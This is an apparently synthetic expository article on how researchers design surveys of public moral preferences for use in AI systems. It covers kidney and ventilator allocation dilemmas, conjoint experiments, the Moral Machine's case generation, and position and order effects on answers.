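# Designing surveys of public moral preferences for AI value trade-offs

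## What these surveys ask and why AI developers use them

In surveys of moral preferences, researchers describe imagined dilemmas to members of the public and ask which outcome should happen. Topics have included donor organs, self-driving car crashes and the distribution of donated food. Computer scientists, psychologists and economists use the answers to set the priorities of automated systems, or to check whether a system's choices resemble those of ordinary people.

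A typical question describes two patients who need a kidney when only one is available. Patient A is 35, had four alcoholic drinks a day before the diagnosis and has two young children. Patient B is 60, had one drink a day and has no dependants. Respondents choose who should receive the kidney.

In *Indecision Modeling*, McElfresh, Chan and colleagues (2020) put questions of this form to Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Respondents first read a short briefing, which said that the operation almost always succeeds and that the patient who goes without it will stay on dialysis and probably die within a year. Patient A always appeared on the left and Patient B on the right. In the larger of the two studies, each respondent judged 40 pairs. The researchers also included a few trick pairs in which one patient was already dead, so that they could exclude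 respondents who were not reading.

### The parts of the question

The kidney question is an *allocation dilemma*, an imagined case in which a benefit or harm must go to one person or group and not another. Age, drinking and number of dependants are its *features*, the characteristics the researchers vary from case to case. A feature's value in one case is its *level*. McElfresh and colleagues drew ages from 25 to 70, drinks from one to five a day, and zero, one or two dependants. One level of each feature makes up a *profile*, such as "35 years old, four drinks, two children". These levels allow 46 × 5 × 3 = 690 profiles and about 238,000 possible pairs, of which each respondent saw 40. The researchers' conclusions about the other pairs depend on a statistical model.

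In a *pairwise comparison*, respondents see two profiles side by side and are asked to choose one. The question is also a *forced choice* if they must name A or B, with no way to abstain or to treat the two alike. A pairwise comparison can include a third answer, and McElfresh and colleagues gave half their respondents one ("flip a coin").

The question matters to AI designers because it contains a *value trade-off*, a choice in which serving one value means sacrificing another. Giving the kidney to Patient A probably saves more years of life and keeps a parent for two children. It also passes over someone who drank less, which will trouble respondents who think people should bear the consequences of their own habits. Researchers often include pairs of patients who differ only in age, to isolate the effect of that feature. Even these pairs involve a trade-off, between years of life and equal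 treatment, for respondents who think age should not count. Whether they can express that view depends on the answers the survey offers.

A respondent's *moral preference* is their judgement of which option should be chosen, as shown by their answers. The word "preference" can mislead here because it comes from economics, where it usually refers to tastes. Smeele, Chorus and colleagues (2023), in *Towards machine learning for moral choice analysis in health economics*, cite the economist John Harsanyi's distinction between personal preferences, which reflect a person's own interests and those of people close to them, and moral preferences. The kidney surveys are meant to measure moral preferences, so Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked who *should* get the kidney rather than to whom the respondent would give it.

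### Why designers ask

*Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) gives three reasons for having computers make some moral decisions. Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to step in, as when a car has a fraction of a second before a collision. Others, such as which advertisement to show, are too small to be worth anyone's attention individually, but they add up. And some moral decisions are tied to a calculation that people cannot do.

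Kidney exchange belongs to the last group. A patient may have a relative who is willing to donate but whose kidney is incompatible. Exchanges in the United States, the United Kingdom and the Netherlands let such pairs swap donors, using algorithms to search for the best set of swaps among many possibilities. The algorithm needs a weight for each possible transplant, and according to Freedman and colleagues, committees often set these weights ad hoc. The software therefore already uses a judgement about whose transplant matters more, and treating all patients identically would also be a judgement.

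Surveys start from people's verdicts on particular cases, so designers don't have to choose an ethical theory and program the machine to apply it. Freedman and colleagues object to the theory-based approach on the grounds that ethicists support many different theories, that insisting on one is hard to justify, and that the theories are too vague to implement. Surveys also fit the democratic idea that "those who will be impacted should be consulted", which *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2025) takes from earlier work on human-centred design. Advocates add that a trained model can apply people's values at a scale no panel could manage, and without some of the lapses of human judgement.

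These surveys give designers evidence of what the public would accept, but they don't establish that the majority is right about how to allocate kidneys. How much authority that evidence deserves is a separate question.

The kidney question has become a standard test case partly because there is a real shortage. McElfresh and colleagues report that about 100,000 people in the United States needed a transplant in 2020, and that about 22,000 transplants had been performed so far that year. They warn that their scenario leaves out most of the medical and logistical problems of transplantation, and that their results should not guide transplant policy. The same caution applies to most of the literature, which uses kidney allocation to test methods for finding out what people value.

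### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists have two ways of finding out what people want, which *Scaling up health interventions in resource-poor countries* (Pokhrel, 2006) compares. Researchers infer *revealed preferences* from real choices, an approach that goes back to the economist Paul Samuelson. If people travel for hours to reach one clinic when another is nearer, the journey is evidence of how much they value the first clinic. *Stated preferences* are people's answers about imagined cases. The kidney question collects stated preferences, as does every other survey of this type.

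Revealed preferences are attractive because people can say they would choose something without having to act on it. Pokhrel calls suspicion of stated answers "healthy scepticism" and lists further worries, such as that answers depend on how much information respondents receive and that preferences change over time. But researchers often cannot tell from a record of real choices *why* people chose as they did. The clinic's visitors may have come for the doctor, the price or the shorter queue, and these tend to go together. In an imagined case, the researcher can change one feature while holding the rest fixed.

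The main reason to use surveys for AI systems is that revealed preferences exist only for things people can already choose. *Stated patient preferences for overnight at-home diagnostic assessment of sleep disorders* makes this point about medical technologies. It also applies to a kidney allocation algorithm that does not exist yet. Even where such an algorithm exists, members of the public do not allocate kidneys, so they leave no record of allocations to study. Doctors and transplant committees do leave one, but their decisions reflect the rules they work under as well as their values.

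This makes the answers hard to check. The same sleep-disorder study reports that stated choices in healthcare have predicted real behaviour well, but researchers can test that only because patients later accept or refuse a real treatment. A respondent who gives the imaginary kidney to Patient A will never face the real decision, so researchers have no real choice to compare the answer with. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded or asked again.

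### From features to a working system

Going from a questionnaire to an AI system takes a series of decisions, and the researchers make most of them. Freedman and colleagues went through the whole series in a single project, with surveys in 2016 and 2017, so their project is a convenient guide.

To choose features, they first asked 100 people to name four characteristics that a kidney policy "morally ought to take into account" and four that it ought not, then kept the three most popular: age, health-related behaviour and general health. A feature dropped at this step can't receive any weight later, however much respondents would have cared about it.

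Next they built the cases by giving each feature two levels. The people described were 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and had either no other major health problem or skin cancer in remission. Three features with two levels each give eight profiles and 28 possible pairs. The distance between levels is easy to overlook, but a survey that contrasts 30 with 70 will tend to make age look more important than one that contrasts 50 with 55, even if the same people answer both.

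Another 289 people then judged all 28 pairs in random order, with one profile shown above the other. For half of these people, the researchers swapped top and bottom. The swap guards against a *position effect*, a change in answers caused by where or when an item appears rather than by what it says. If respondents tend to favour whichever patient they read about first, a fixed layout would make that habit look like a moral view.

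Respondents could only choose one patient or the other. McElfresh and colleagues note, citing earlier research, that the available answers and the order of the questions affect the preferences people express. According to Boerstler and colleagues, surveys for AI almost always ask each person a question only once, so researchers cannot tell whether an answer reflects a lasting view or a passing mood.

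The 289 respondents made 8,092 choices, and a statistical model turned these into a score for each profile. The usual models in this field come from *random utility theory*. In these models, an option's total value to the respondent is the sum of the values of its features plus some random variation, and the respondent picks the option with the higher total. Smeele and colleagues think this assumption is risky for moral choices. People facing a dilemma often rely on emotion or a rule of thumb, or believe that a patient has a right to care regardless of the total benefit. The model will still produce weights for these people, even though they didn't choose by adding up the values of features.

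Combining many people's answers into one ranking, set of weights or rule is called *aggregation*. Freedman and colleagues had no separate step for this, because they pooled everyone's choices before estimating the scores. If half the respondents cared a great deal about drinking and half not at all, the pooled weight would show a moderate concern that nobody held. The result also depends on who answered. Online workers are not representative of the country, and Freedman and colleagues say that a real exchange would have to involve patients, donors and surgeons.

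Developers can build the numbers from a survey into a system, or leave the system as it is and compare its choices with the human answers. Freedman and colleagues built theirs into a system, but only in simulations and only to break ties between sets of swaps that would save the same number of patients. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025) made the comparison instead. They gave language models, the programs behind chatbots, 14 pairs of kidney patients that people had already judged, and repeated the set 60 times for each model. They compared the proportions of answers as well as the majority verdicts, because a model that always picks the more popular patient would agree perfectly with the majority but misrepresent a public that splits 60 to 40.

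### Where the method came from

The dilemmas come from moral philosophy. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one track, where five men are working, to another, where there is one. This became the trolley problem. The same essay includes a case much closer to the kidney question, in which a patient needs a hospital's whole supply of a scarce drug, and then five others arrive who could each live on a fifth of it. Foot used these cases to test a principle about the difference between intending a death and foreseeing it, not to poll people. She concluded that much depends on a different distinction, between the duty to avoid injuring people and the duty to help them. The drug case and the choice between the two kidney patients are both conflicts of "aid against aid".

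In the usual trolley experiment, as Boerstler and colleagues point out, respondents choose between acting and doing nothing. In the kidney question, both answers are actions. This difference limits what AI designers can learn from trolley experiments, because the findings may not carry over to choices between two actions.

The questionnaire format has a separate history in mathematical psychology and marketing. *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) traces the theory to a 1964 article by Duncan Luce and John Tukey, and the marketing use to Paul Green and Vithala Rao in 1971. Firms wanted to know which attributes of a product made people buy it. Sociologists developed a similar tool, called "vignettes", in the 1970s. Hainmueller and colleagues brought the method to political science as the *conjoint experiment*, the form that many AI studies now follow.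 Researchers vary several features at random and infer from people's choices how much each one counts.

Their reason for varying many features at once also applies to kidney allocation. They describe an earlier experiment on attitudes to immigration that changed an immigrant's face, name and country of origin together. Respondents reacted, but no one could tell whether they were reacting to the face, the name, the country or some other trait they inferred, such as religion or education. A survey that described a patient only as "elderly" would have the same fault, because respondents might assume poor health and grown-up children. Stating each feature and randomising it separately reduces the problem. In one of their own surveys, they asked Americans to choose between imaginary presidential candidates who differed in eight features, and they defended the forced choice by arguing that voters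 also have only one ballot.

Health economists arrived at much the same design through their work on rationing care. Public health services cannot pay for everything, and Charny, Lewis and Farrow (1989) observed in *Choosing who shall not be treated in the NHS* that planners were increasingly turning to the quality-adjusted life year, which combines how long patients live with how well. This unit lets planners compare very different treatments, but it does not settle whether a year of life should count equally for everyone. To learn what people thought, economists took up the *discrete choice experiment*, their name for a survey of repeated choices between described options. According to *Application of Discrete Choice Experiment in Health Care*, Jordan Louviere and George Woodworth pioneered the technique and Carol Propper introduced it to health economics. Its use in that field began in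 the 1990s, according to *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*.

Some early surveys asked how to allocate donor organs. Ratcliffe (2000), in *Public preferences for the allocation of donor liver grafts for transplantation*, asked employees of a British university to divide 100 livers between two groups of 100 patients, who differed in how long they had waited, among other things. Respondents could split the livers evenly, so they were not forced to choose one group. Clark, Leech and colleagues (2012), in *Who should be prioritized for renal transplantation?*, used the same method as current surveys, though the answers were not meant for an AI system. They asked more than a thousand British patients, carers, donors, donors' relatives and health workers to make nine choices between Patient A and Patient B for one kidney, with age and number of dependants among the patients'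 features.

The AI studies combined these lines of research. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015, published in *Science* in 2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan asked people for the most moral way to program a self-driving car that must sacrifice either its passenger or a larger number of pedestrians. They also conceived the Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016 where visitors worldwide decided whom such a car should spare. Other groups soon used its data to train models that predict moral judgements, and the kidney studies followed. The format has hardly changed since. A sample screen in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) again shows Patient A and Patient B, though the features now include how many hours a week each could work after the transplant and the chance that rejection will make the new kidney fail within a year.

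## Choosing which features of the people vary

Researchers who write an allocation dilemma must decide whether to vary each characteristic the people in it could have, hold it fixed or leave it unmentioned. In McElfresh and colleagues' kidney question, age, drinking and dependants vary, while the briefing fixes the operation's chance of success. The patients' jobs and religions go unmentioned, so respondents can ignore or imagine them.

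If several features change together, as the immigrant's face, name and country did in the experiment described earlier, their separate effects cannot be measured. Conjoint experiments usually avoid this by having a computer draw each feature at random, independently of the others. Over thousands of profiles, the 70-year-olds then have the same mix of drinking habits and dependants as the 30-year-olds. If respondents still choose the 70-year-olds less often, the reason must be their age or something that respondents infer from it. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) states that this randomisation makes the effects measurable and that researchers set the odds of each level beforehand.

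### How the Moral Machine generates its cases

Visitors to the Moral Machine see a self-driving car whose brakes have failed and choose which of two groups it will kill. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) point out in *The Moral Machine experiment* that earlier surveys typically tested one preference, such as sparing the young, or a combination of two or three. They wanted to compare nine, which produces millions of possible cases, so they wrote a program to generate the cases and let anyone with an internet connection answer.

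The program has 20 characters. Seven types have a male and a female version: adult, elderly person, child, large person, athlete, executive and doctor. The other six characters are a pregnant woman, a baby in a stroller, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. Each session has 13 dilemmas. Two come from each of six dimensions, and the program picks the characters in the remaining dilemma at random.

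| Dimension | How the program pairs characters | Distinct cases |
|---|---|---|
| Species | a pet with a human | 193,038 |
| Social value | a character of lower standing with one of higher standing | 58,547 |
| Gender | a female character with the male character of the same type | 791 |
| Age | a younger character with an older one of the same sex | 461 |
| Fitness | a less fit character with a fitter one of the same sex | 461 |
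| Number | the same group on both sides, plus one to four extra characters on one side | 1,168,629 |

To build a gender case, the program first picks a group size from one to five. If it picks three, it might draw a female doctor with a male doctor, a girl with a boy, and a large woman with a large man. The female characters form one group and the male characters the other, so the groups differ only in gender.

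The program then varies three more dimensions of each case: which group dies if the car stays on course (two possibilities), whether both groups are pedestrians or one is inside the car (three), and whether crossing signals are absent, make a group's crossing legal, or make it illegal (three). That multiplies the 1,421,927 cases in the table by 18, giving 25,594,686. This total overstates the breadth of coverage, because 82% of the cases are about the number of characters. The age results come from only 461 different line-ups.

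Some of the program's constraints keep the effects of different features separate. Without the matching by type, a female doctor could face a male criminal, and a preference for doctors would look like a preference for women. The social-value pairs are not matched this way, and Awad and colleagues put the pregnant woman in the high-value group along with doctors and executives. So for their main result on social status, they kept only the cases that set homeless people against executives.

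Other constraints exclude impossible scenes, which complicates the analysis. Passengers can't jaywalk, so the program never assigns them a legal or illegal crossing. If researchers pooled all the cases, they would be comparing passengers with pedestrians, some of whom were crossing illegally. Awad and colleagues avoided this by comparing the two groups only in scenes without signals.

The results also depend on which groups face each other. In the cases behind the main findings on age, young characters always face older ones. Awad and colleagues expect that adding an equal number of cases with similar groups on both sides would halve the measured effects of age, gender, fitness, status and species. When two groups of children face each other, one lives and one dies whatever the respondent thinks about age, so these cases would pull the average effect towards zero even if nobody's preferences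 changed.

Visitors from 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions. They most strongly preferred to spare humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. A young group's chance of survival was 49 percentage points higher than an older group's, so visitors chose the younger group about three times in four. They also favoured women, fitter people, people of higher status and pedestrians who crossed legally, though less strongly. They preferred letting the car stay on course by only six points.

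These preferences varied between countries. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by the pattern of their answers. The preference for the young was much weaker in an "Eastern" cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and stronger in a "Southern" one made up largely of Latin American countries. It also conflicts with the guidelines of a German government commission, which in 2017 rejected any distinction by personal features such as age. Awad and colleagues don't think policymakers have to follow the public on this, but they warn of a backlash when a self-driving car first sacrifices a child. (Critics object that visitors had no way to say that age should not count.)

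The visitors were self-selected, and about 70% were men. When the researchers reweighted the American answers to match the census, most effects changed little, although reweighting can't correct for differences between people who visit such a site and people who don't. The cases also assume the car can identify everyone exactly and predict with certainty who will die. Awad and colleagues call this technologically unrealistic but say they needed the assumption to keep the project manageable.

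### Varying eight features independently

Each Moral Machine character has a fixed set of traits. There is no elderly athlete, for example, so the answers can't show whether fitness would make up for age. In *Fair allocation of resources in the moral dilemma of triage*, Keßler and Krumpal (2025) instead varied the traits independently. They asked 1,998 people in North America and Europe to imagine that they sat on an ethics committee with one ventilator and two patients, neither of whom had any real chance of surviving without it. A computer drew eight features for each patient, with every level equally likely. This allowed 576 different patients, and the only pairs ruled out were those with two identical patients.

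Each respondent judged ten pairs. The first five were forced choices, which produced the effects below. Each effect is an average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in a patient's chance of being chosen when one feature changes level.

| Feature | Comparison | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of survival | 50% rather than 20% | +18.6 |
| | 80% rather than 20% | +29.9 |
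| Age | 50 rather than 25 | −11.5 |
| | 75 rather than 25 | −28.3 |
| Children | has children | +9.4 |
| Vaccination | vaccinated | +7.7 |
| Volunteer work | volunteers | +3.8 |
| Weight | overweight | −3 |
| Disability | has a disability | −1 (not significant) |
| Ventilation | already on the ventilator | about 0 |

Because all eight features varied in the same questions, researchers can compare their effects on one scale. Being 75 rather than 25 counted against a patient almost as much as having a 20% rather than an 80% chance of survival, and three times as much as having children counted in a patient's favor. As in any such survey, these ratios depend on how far apart the levels of each feature are.

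Keßler and Krumpal also asked respondents how fair they found various general rules. Among those who thought it fair to treat the youngest first, the penalty for being 75 was 17.5 points larger than among the rest. People's choices therefore agreed to some extent with the principles they endorsed, which gives some support for interpreting the choices as moral preferences.

### One feature per question or several

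Researchers can also ask about one feature at a time. Wilkinson, Zohny and colleagues (2020), in *Which factors should be included in triage?*, gave 763 British adults ventilator dilemmas in which the two patients usually differed in only one way. They told respondents that the patients were otherwise alike, and offered a coin toss as a third answer.

This format is easy to follow, and it can show where a difference becomes too small to matter. Most respondents chose the patient with the better chance of survival when the gap was large, but about half tossed a coin when the chances were 49% and 51%, and 65% did so when the patients were aged 71 and 72. Keßler and Krumpal could not have found such a threshold because their patients were aged 25, 50 or 75.

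Its weakness, which Wilkinson and colleagues acknowledge, is that it does not show how much one feature counts against another. In their survey, between 71% and 79% chose the younger patient when the age gap was large, and 80% chose a patient with three young children over one with no dependants. These figures can't be used to predict what people would choose if the older patient were the parent. Finding out requires a question in which the features conflict. Wilkinson and colleagues included one, in which 44% chose a less frail patient of 82 and 31% chose a frailer patient of 66.

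A feature also appears to have a larger effect when it is the only difference between the people being compared. Keßler and Krumpal's 9.4-point effect for children averages over all their pairs, including the half or so in which both patients had children or neither did. Those pairs add nothing to the effect, so the gap in the remaining pairs must have been about 19 points, meaning that respondents chose the parent roughly 59% of the time. In Wilkinson and colleagues' single-feature question, the figure was 80%. "Three young children" is a more vivid description than "has children", and the samples differ, but one would expect a difference in this direction, because even a respondent who cares only slightly about parenthood has a reason to choose the parent when the patients are otherwise identical. A single-feature question therefore shows the direction of a preference better than its strength.

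A third approach is to have people rate features without choosing between patients. *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* (Chan, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2022) reports two British surveys, the second of which asked 505 people whether each of 30 features should count for or against a patient. Only 21% said that being older than the other patient should count against someone, and the average rating slightly favoured the older patient. This is hard to reconcile with Wilkinson and colleagues' survey, in which large majorities favoured the younger patient. Discussing a similar result for frailty, Chan and colleagues suggest that people may rate a feature favourably but still choose against a patient who has it when they have to pick one. An AI designer who relied on the ratings would therefore give older patients a slight advantage, even though people's choices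 favour younger ones.

### What respondents read into a feature

Randomly varying the features separates the effect of age from that of the other features shown, but not from that of whatever respondents associate with age. In their first survey, Chan and colleagues asked 525 people to name features that should matter and explain why. For age, 64% of the explanations were medical, such as life expectancy or the prospect of recovery, and only 7% explicitly appealed to something non-medical.

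In *Disentangling Causal Mechanisms in Conjoint Experiments Using Mediation*, Aklin, Goplerud and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of inference directly, using imaginary candidates for mayor. They divided about 4,500 Americans into three groups. One group chose between candidates whose party was not shown, and another chose between candidates with a randomly drawn party. The third group only guessed each candidate's party from the other features. They guessed that 70% of Black candidates were Democrats, compared with 30% of white candidates. When the researchers combined the three groups' answers, they found that race affected votes largely through these guesses about party.

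Including the inferred feature changes the result. If voters aren't shown a candidate's party, the effect of race includes everything they infer about party, whereas showing it leaves only the effect of race that remains once they know the party. Aklin and colleagues argue that both quantities are legitimate and that researchers go wrong when they mistake one for the other. They suggest asking a separate group what they infer, which would work just as well for patients. However, using those guesses to estimate how much each inference contributed requires further assumptions that random variation can't guarantee.

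In allocation dilemmas, the obvious hidden feature is the number of years a patient has left. The Moral Machine's pictures of old and young people don't show it. Keßler and Krumpal state each patient's chance of surviving the illness but not how long the patient would then live. They interpret the effect of age as a wish to save more years of life. The effect could also come from the "fair innings" view described by Chan and colleagues, that everyone is entitled to a certain span of life and that those who have not yet had it should come first.

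Wilkinson and colleagues came closest to separating the two. In the questions that produced majorities of 71% to 79% for the younger patient, both patients had the same chance of survival and the same life expectancy. When the researchers instead linked age to the chance of survival, even more respondents chose the younger patient. Age therefore seems to count partly as a sign of medical benefit and partly for its own sake. However, the test depends on respondents believing that an 82-year-old and a 55-year-old could expect to live the same number of additional years, and some may not have. Wilkinson and colleagues raise the same doubt about their question on race, where some respondents may have assumed different outcomes despite the instructions.

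If a designer takes the weight for age from a survey that omits life expectancy, and then builds an AI system that also scores life expectancy, the system will count it twice.

### Unlikely people and borrowed importance

Researchers can respond to the problem of inference by stating more features, but drawing each feature independently also produces people who are rare in real life. Keßler and Krumpal point out that being overweight and some disabilities often go with poorer health and a lower chance of survival, whereas these features are unrelated in their experiment. Respondents may find such patients hard to believe, and the measured effects are averages over a mix of patients that no hospital will have. Researchers can exclude the strangest combinations, as the Moral Machine's programmers did, but the features are then less independent and their effects are harder to separate.

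A feature may also influence respondents simply because the survey displays it. Fu and Li (2024), in *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment*, model this by giving every consideration in a real decision a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. Respondents attend only to the displayed features, so the weights of those features are scaled up until they add up to 1. If their combined weight in real life is S, the survey multiplies each feature's effect by 1/S. A survey whose features account for 40% of a real decision would therefore make each look 2.5 times as important as it is. In this simple version, all the effects grow in proportion, so their ranking stays the same. Fu and Li add that people give extra attention to whichever feature contrasts most sharply between the profiles, which can change the ranking or even reverse an effect.

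If they are right, effects should shrink as researchers add features. Across 67 experiments on political candidates, Fu and Li found that a candidate's gender had a smaller effect where profiles had more features. They then showed 1,200 Americans candidate profiles with two, four, six, eight or ten features. The effect of gender again tended to fall as the number of features rose, although the eight-feature group did not fit the pattern. Attention may explain this decline, but Aklin and colleagues cite it as evidence for inference, because voters have less to guess from gender when profiles include more features. These studies concern elections, so they don't show how much either explanation matters in moral dilemmas.

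When Chan and colleagues asked people to name relevant features themselves, only 3% mentioned pregnancy and 5% mentioned waiting time. When other respondents saw these features on a list, 86% said that pregnancy should count in a patient's favour and 84% said the same of a long wait. Chan and colleagues conclude that how easily a feature comes to mind is a poor guide to how much people care about it. Conversely, the figure for age, which 81% named, may overstate how much people care about it, because the instructions had used age as an example.

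Respondents were quite willing to dismiss listed features, which is evidence against the objection that the list created the concern. More than three quarters said that being female or belonging to a racial minority should make no difference. Keßler and Krumpal's respondents likewise gave no weight to whether a patient was already on the ventilator. Since respondents can ignore a listed feature but can't give weight to one that was left out, a list that is somewhat too long seems safer than one that is too short, as long as respondents don't stop reading.

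### What people say they weigh

Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public between January and July 2024 to find out how people use such features. Participants imagined helping a hospital committee write rules for allocating kidneys. They first said which features should and should not count, then talked through three pairs of patients. The patients differed in the years of life they would gain, dependants, obesity, weekly working hours, time on the waiting list and past serious crimes. The first pair used two features that the participant had called relevant, one favouring each patient. The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, in which many people had changed their answers to these pairs.

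Almost all participants mentioned age without prompting, and eight used it as a stand-in for life expectancy. Participants who agreed that a feature mattered often disagreed about why. Some counted time on the waiting list because it signalled urgency, some because it reflected suffering on dialysis, and some because they thought it fair to serve people in turn. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it predicted poor care of the new kidney, others because they blamed the patient for the illness. A survey might give both groups the same weight for drinking. The two groups would judge a patient who had quit drinking years ago differently, but the survey would show this only if its features could describe such a patient.

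Most participants also simplified the choice before making it. They dropped features they considered irrelevant, usually working hours, and ignored differences that seemed small. One dismissed a two-year difference in waiting time and based the decision on years of life gained. In hard cases, some relied on the most important feature, while others gave each patient points and added them up.

Researchers commonly model such choices with a *linear model*, which gives each patient a score:

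score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here each x is the patient's level on one feature, each w is the weight of that feature, and the patient with the higher score gets the kidney. The points method resembles this, and many participants said that weighing features came closest to what they had done, though they could say only which weights were larger, not by how much. Other habits don't fit a linear model. Three participants cared whether a patient had any dependants but not how many, and no single weight can describe this because the second dependant must add exactly as much as the first. Two others thought that dependants mattered only if the children, or the patient, were young. This is an *interaction*, in which the importance of one feature depends on the level of another, and a model that only gives each feature a separate weight can't represent it. Half of the 20 participants used a threshold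 or some other non-linear rule.

None of this invalidates the averages from a conjoint experiment because, as Awad and colleagues explain, randomisation lets researchers estimate a feature's average effect without assuming that people add up weights. Problems arise when a designer uses those averages as a formula for deciding individual cases. Designers can add thresholds and interactions to the formula or replace it with if-then rules, but Keswani and colleagues doubt that a manageable number of rules would cover every situation. The rules would also have to differ from person to person.

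Using a fixed list also means assuming that people know what matters to them before they start. Four participants changed their opinions during the interview. One had said that working hours should not count, then started using them as a clue to the patient's quality of life. Six were unsure of some judgements, and several wanted information that the profiles did not contain. These are small numbers from a small sample, and the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult pairs. People's accounts of their own reasoning can also be inaccurate. Keswani and colleagues noticed that many participants confused the method they had used with the one they would recommend as policy.

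Keswani and colleagues think a system would lose people's trust if designers trained a neural network only to predict answers accurately, without considering how people reach them. Thirteen of the 20 participants thought AI could help with kidney allocation, but 17 wanted it used cautiously and under close human supervision. One worried that AI systems "don't have my thought process" and might rank the priorities differently.

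## The order in which people, features and questions appear

A questionnaire about who should get a kidney has to show one patient on the left, list one feature first, offer one answer before the others and present one dilemma before the rest. These positions shouldn't affect which patient respondents choose, but they sometimes do, for different reasons in each case. The standard remedies work better for averages than for individual respondents.

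### Left and right

Some respondents pick the same side whatever it shows. They may be in a hurry, or they may find the two patients equally deserving and click wherever the cursor happens to be. Suppose that 60% of people truly favour Patient A over Patient B, and that 10% of respondents always pick the left, whatever their real view. If A is always on the left, A gets all of these respondents and 60% of the others:

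0.10 + 0.90 × 0.60 = 64%

If A is always on the right, it gets votes only from 60% of the others, which is 54% of the total. If a computer chooses the side at random for each respondent, A gets 59%.

Randomising removes the tilt, because neither patient now profits from the layout. It doesn't bring back the true figure. The left-pickers now split evenly between the patients, and if h is their share of respondents, they pull the result towards 50%:

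observed share = (1 − h) × true share + h × 50%

An error of one point is small. In a conjoint experiment, the habit also shrinks every feature's effect by the same proportion, so their ranking doesn't change. Comparisons between groups are less reliable. If people in one country click more carelessly than people in another, they will appear to have weaker moral preferences.

Researchers can sometimes correct this error. The gap between A's results on the left and on the right (64% and 54%) equals the share of respondents who always pick the left, and putting that 10% into the formula recovers the true 60%. But this works only if everyone who always picks one side picks the same side. If another 10% of respondents always pick the right, A gets 58% on either side, so the gap disappears even though the error has doubled to two percentage points.

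Randomising which patient appears on the left doesn't correct any one person's answers. If a designer builds a separate model of each respondent's values, the model of someone who always picks the left will consist of noise. Showing each pair twice, with the sides swapped, identifies these respondents because they choose a different patient each time. But it lengthens the survey, and respondents may recognise the pair and repeat their first answer from memory. When Boerstler and colleagues repeated pairs, they switched the sides at random and reshuffled the order of the features to make recognition less likely. Even then, a person who picks the left twice may be careless or may sincerely think the patients equal.

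Awad and colleagues switched the sides at random in the Moral Machine to avoid "any bias from handedness". As a check, they estimated the effect of each feature separately for groups on the left and on the right, and got very similar results. This check cannot rule out a habit of choosing one side. In a forced choice between opposites, everyone who spares the group on the left sacrifices the group on the right, so the two estimates are almost bound to agree. In the example above, Patient A gets 64% on the left and Patient B would get 46% there, a difference of 18 points. On the right, the figures are 54% and 36%, also a difference of 18 points. A direct test would be to count how often visitors spared the left-hand group, which should be half the time if they have no such habit.

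On phones, the Moral Machine showed one outcome by default instead of placing the two side by side, and visitors had to switch to see the other before committing to a choice. A hurried visitor could accept the default. Awad and colleagues found some differences between phones and computers, but they were not very large, and every preference had the same direction on both.

### The top of the list

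The main worry with features is that people read the first lines and skim the rest. Suppose a survey lists eight features and 20% of respondents read only the top two. If the order is fixed, everyone reads the first two features but only 80% read the other six, which will look less important than they are. If each respondent gets a random order, the skimmers see any given feature a quarter of the time, so each feature reaches 80% + 5% = 85% of respondents. Randomising again spreads the loss evenly without removing it. Order can affect careful readers too, since reading about a patient's serious crimes may change how they regard the two children mentioned on the next line.

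Keßler and Krumpal randomized the order of features once for each participant in their ventilator survey. Boerstler and colleagues randomized it for each pair of patients, using the same order for both patients so that respondents could compare them line by line. Keeping the same order throughout a participant's survey makes the questions easier to read and works well enough for estimating the public's average preferences. It is risky for modeling one person, because a respondent who always sees age first may seem to care about age when they are only responding to whatever is listed first. Reshuffling for every pair avoids this problem but makes each question take more effort. With either method, researchers can measure the problem by comparing a feature's effect at the top of the list with its effect at the bottom.

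The order of the answers matters separately only when the answers are not simply the two profiles. In a written list, a hurried respondent may take the first acceptable answer and never reach "flip a coin" at the end. When an interviewer reads the list aloud, the last answer is the freshest in memory. Researchers can shuffle a list of this kind. They can't shuffle a rating scale, but they can reverse it for half the respondents. (The order of options can also sway language models: when Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values*, reversed it within pairs, the ranking of moral principles changed in 26 of 30 sets.)

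### How one dilemma changes the answer to the next

Most experiments on the order of dilemmas use the trolley problem. In Switch, which is close to Foot's original case, someone can divert a runaway boxcar from five people onto a sidetrack with one person on it. In Push, the only way to save the five is to push a hiker with a heavy backpack into the boxcar's path. Most people accept diverting the boxcar but object to pushing the hiker.

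Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, gave such cases to 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant judged Switch and either Push or Drop, in random order. In Drop, a lever opens a trapdoor beneath the victim. Ratings ran from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

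| Case | Average rating when first | Average rating when second | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the average ratings divided by the typical spread of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average rating of Switch moved a full point, from slightly good to slightly bad. Among people who judged both Push and Switch, 24% gave them the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 45% when Push came first. Many people who first condemned the push then condemned the switch, but most who first accepted the switch did not then accept the push.

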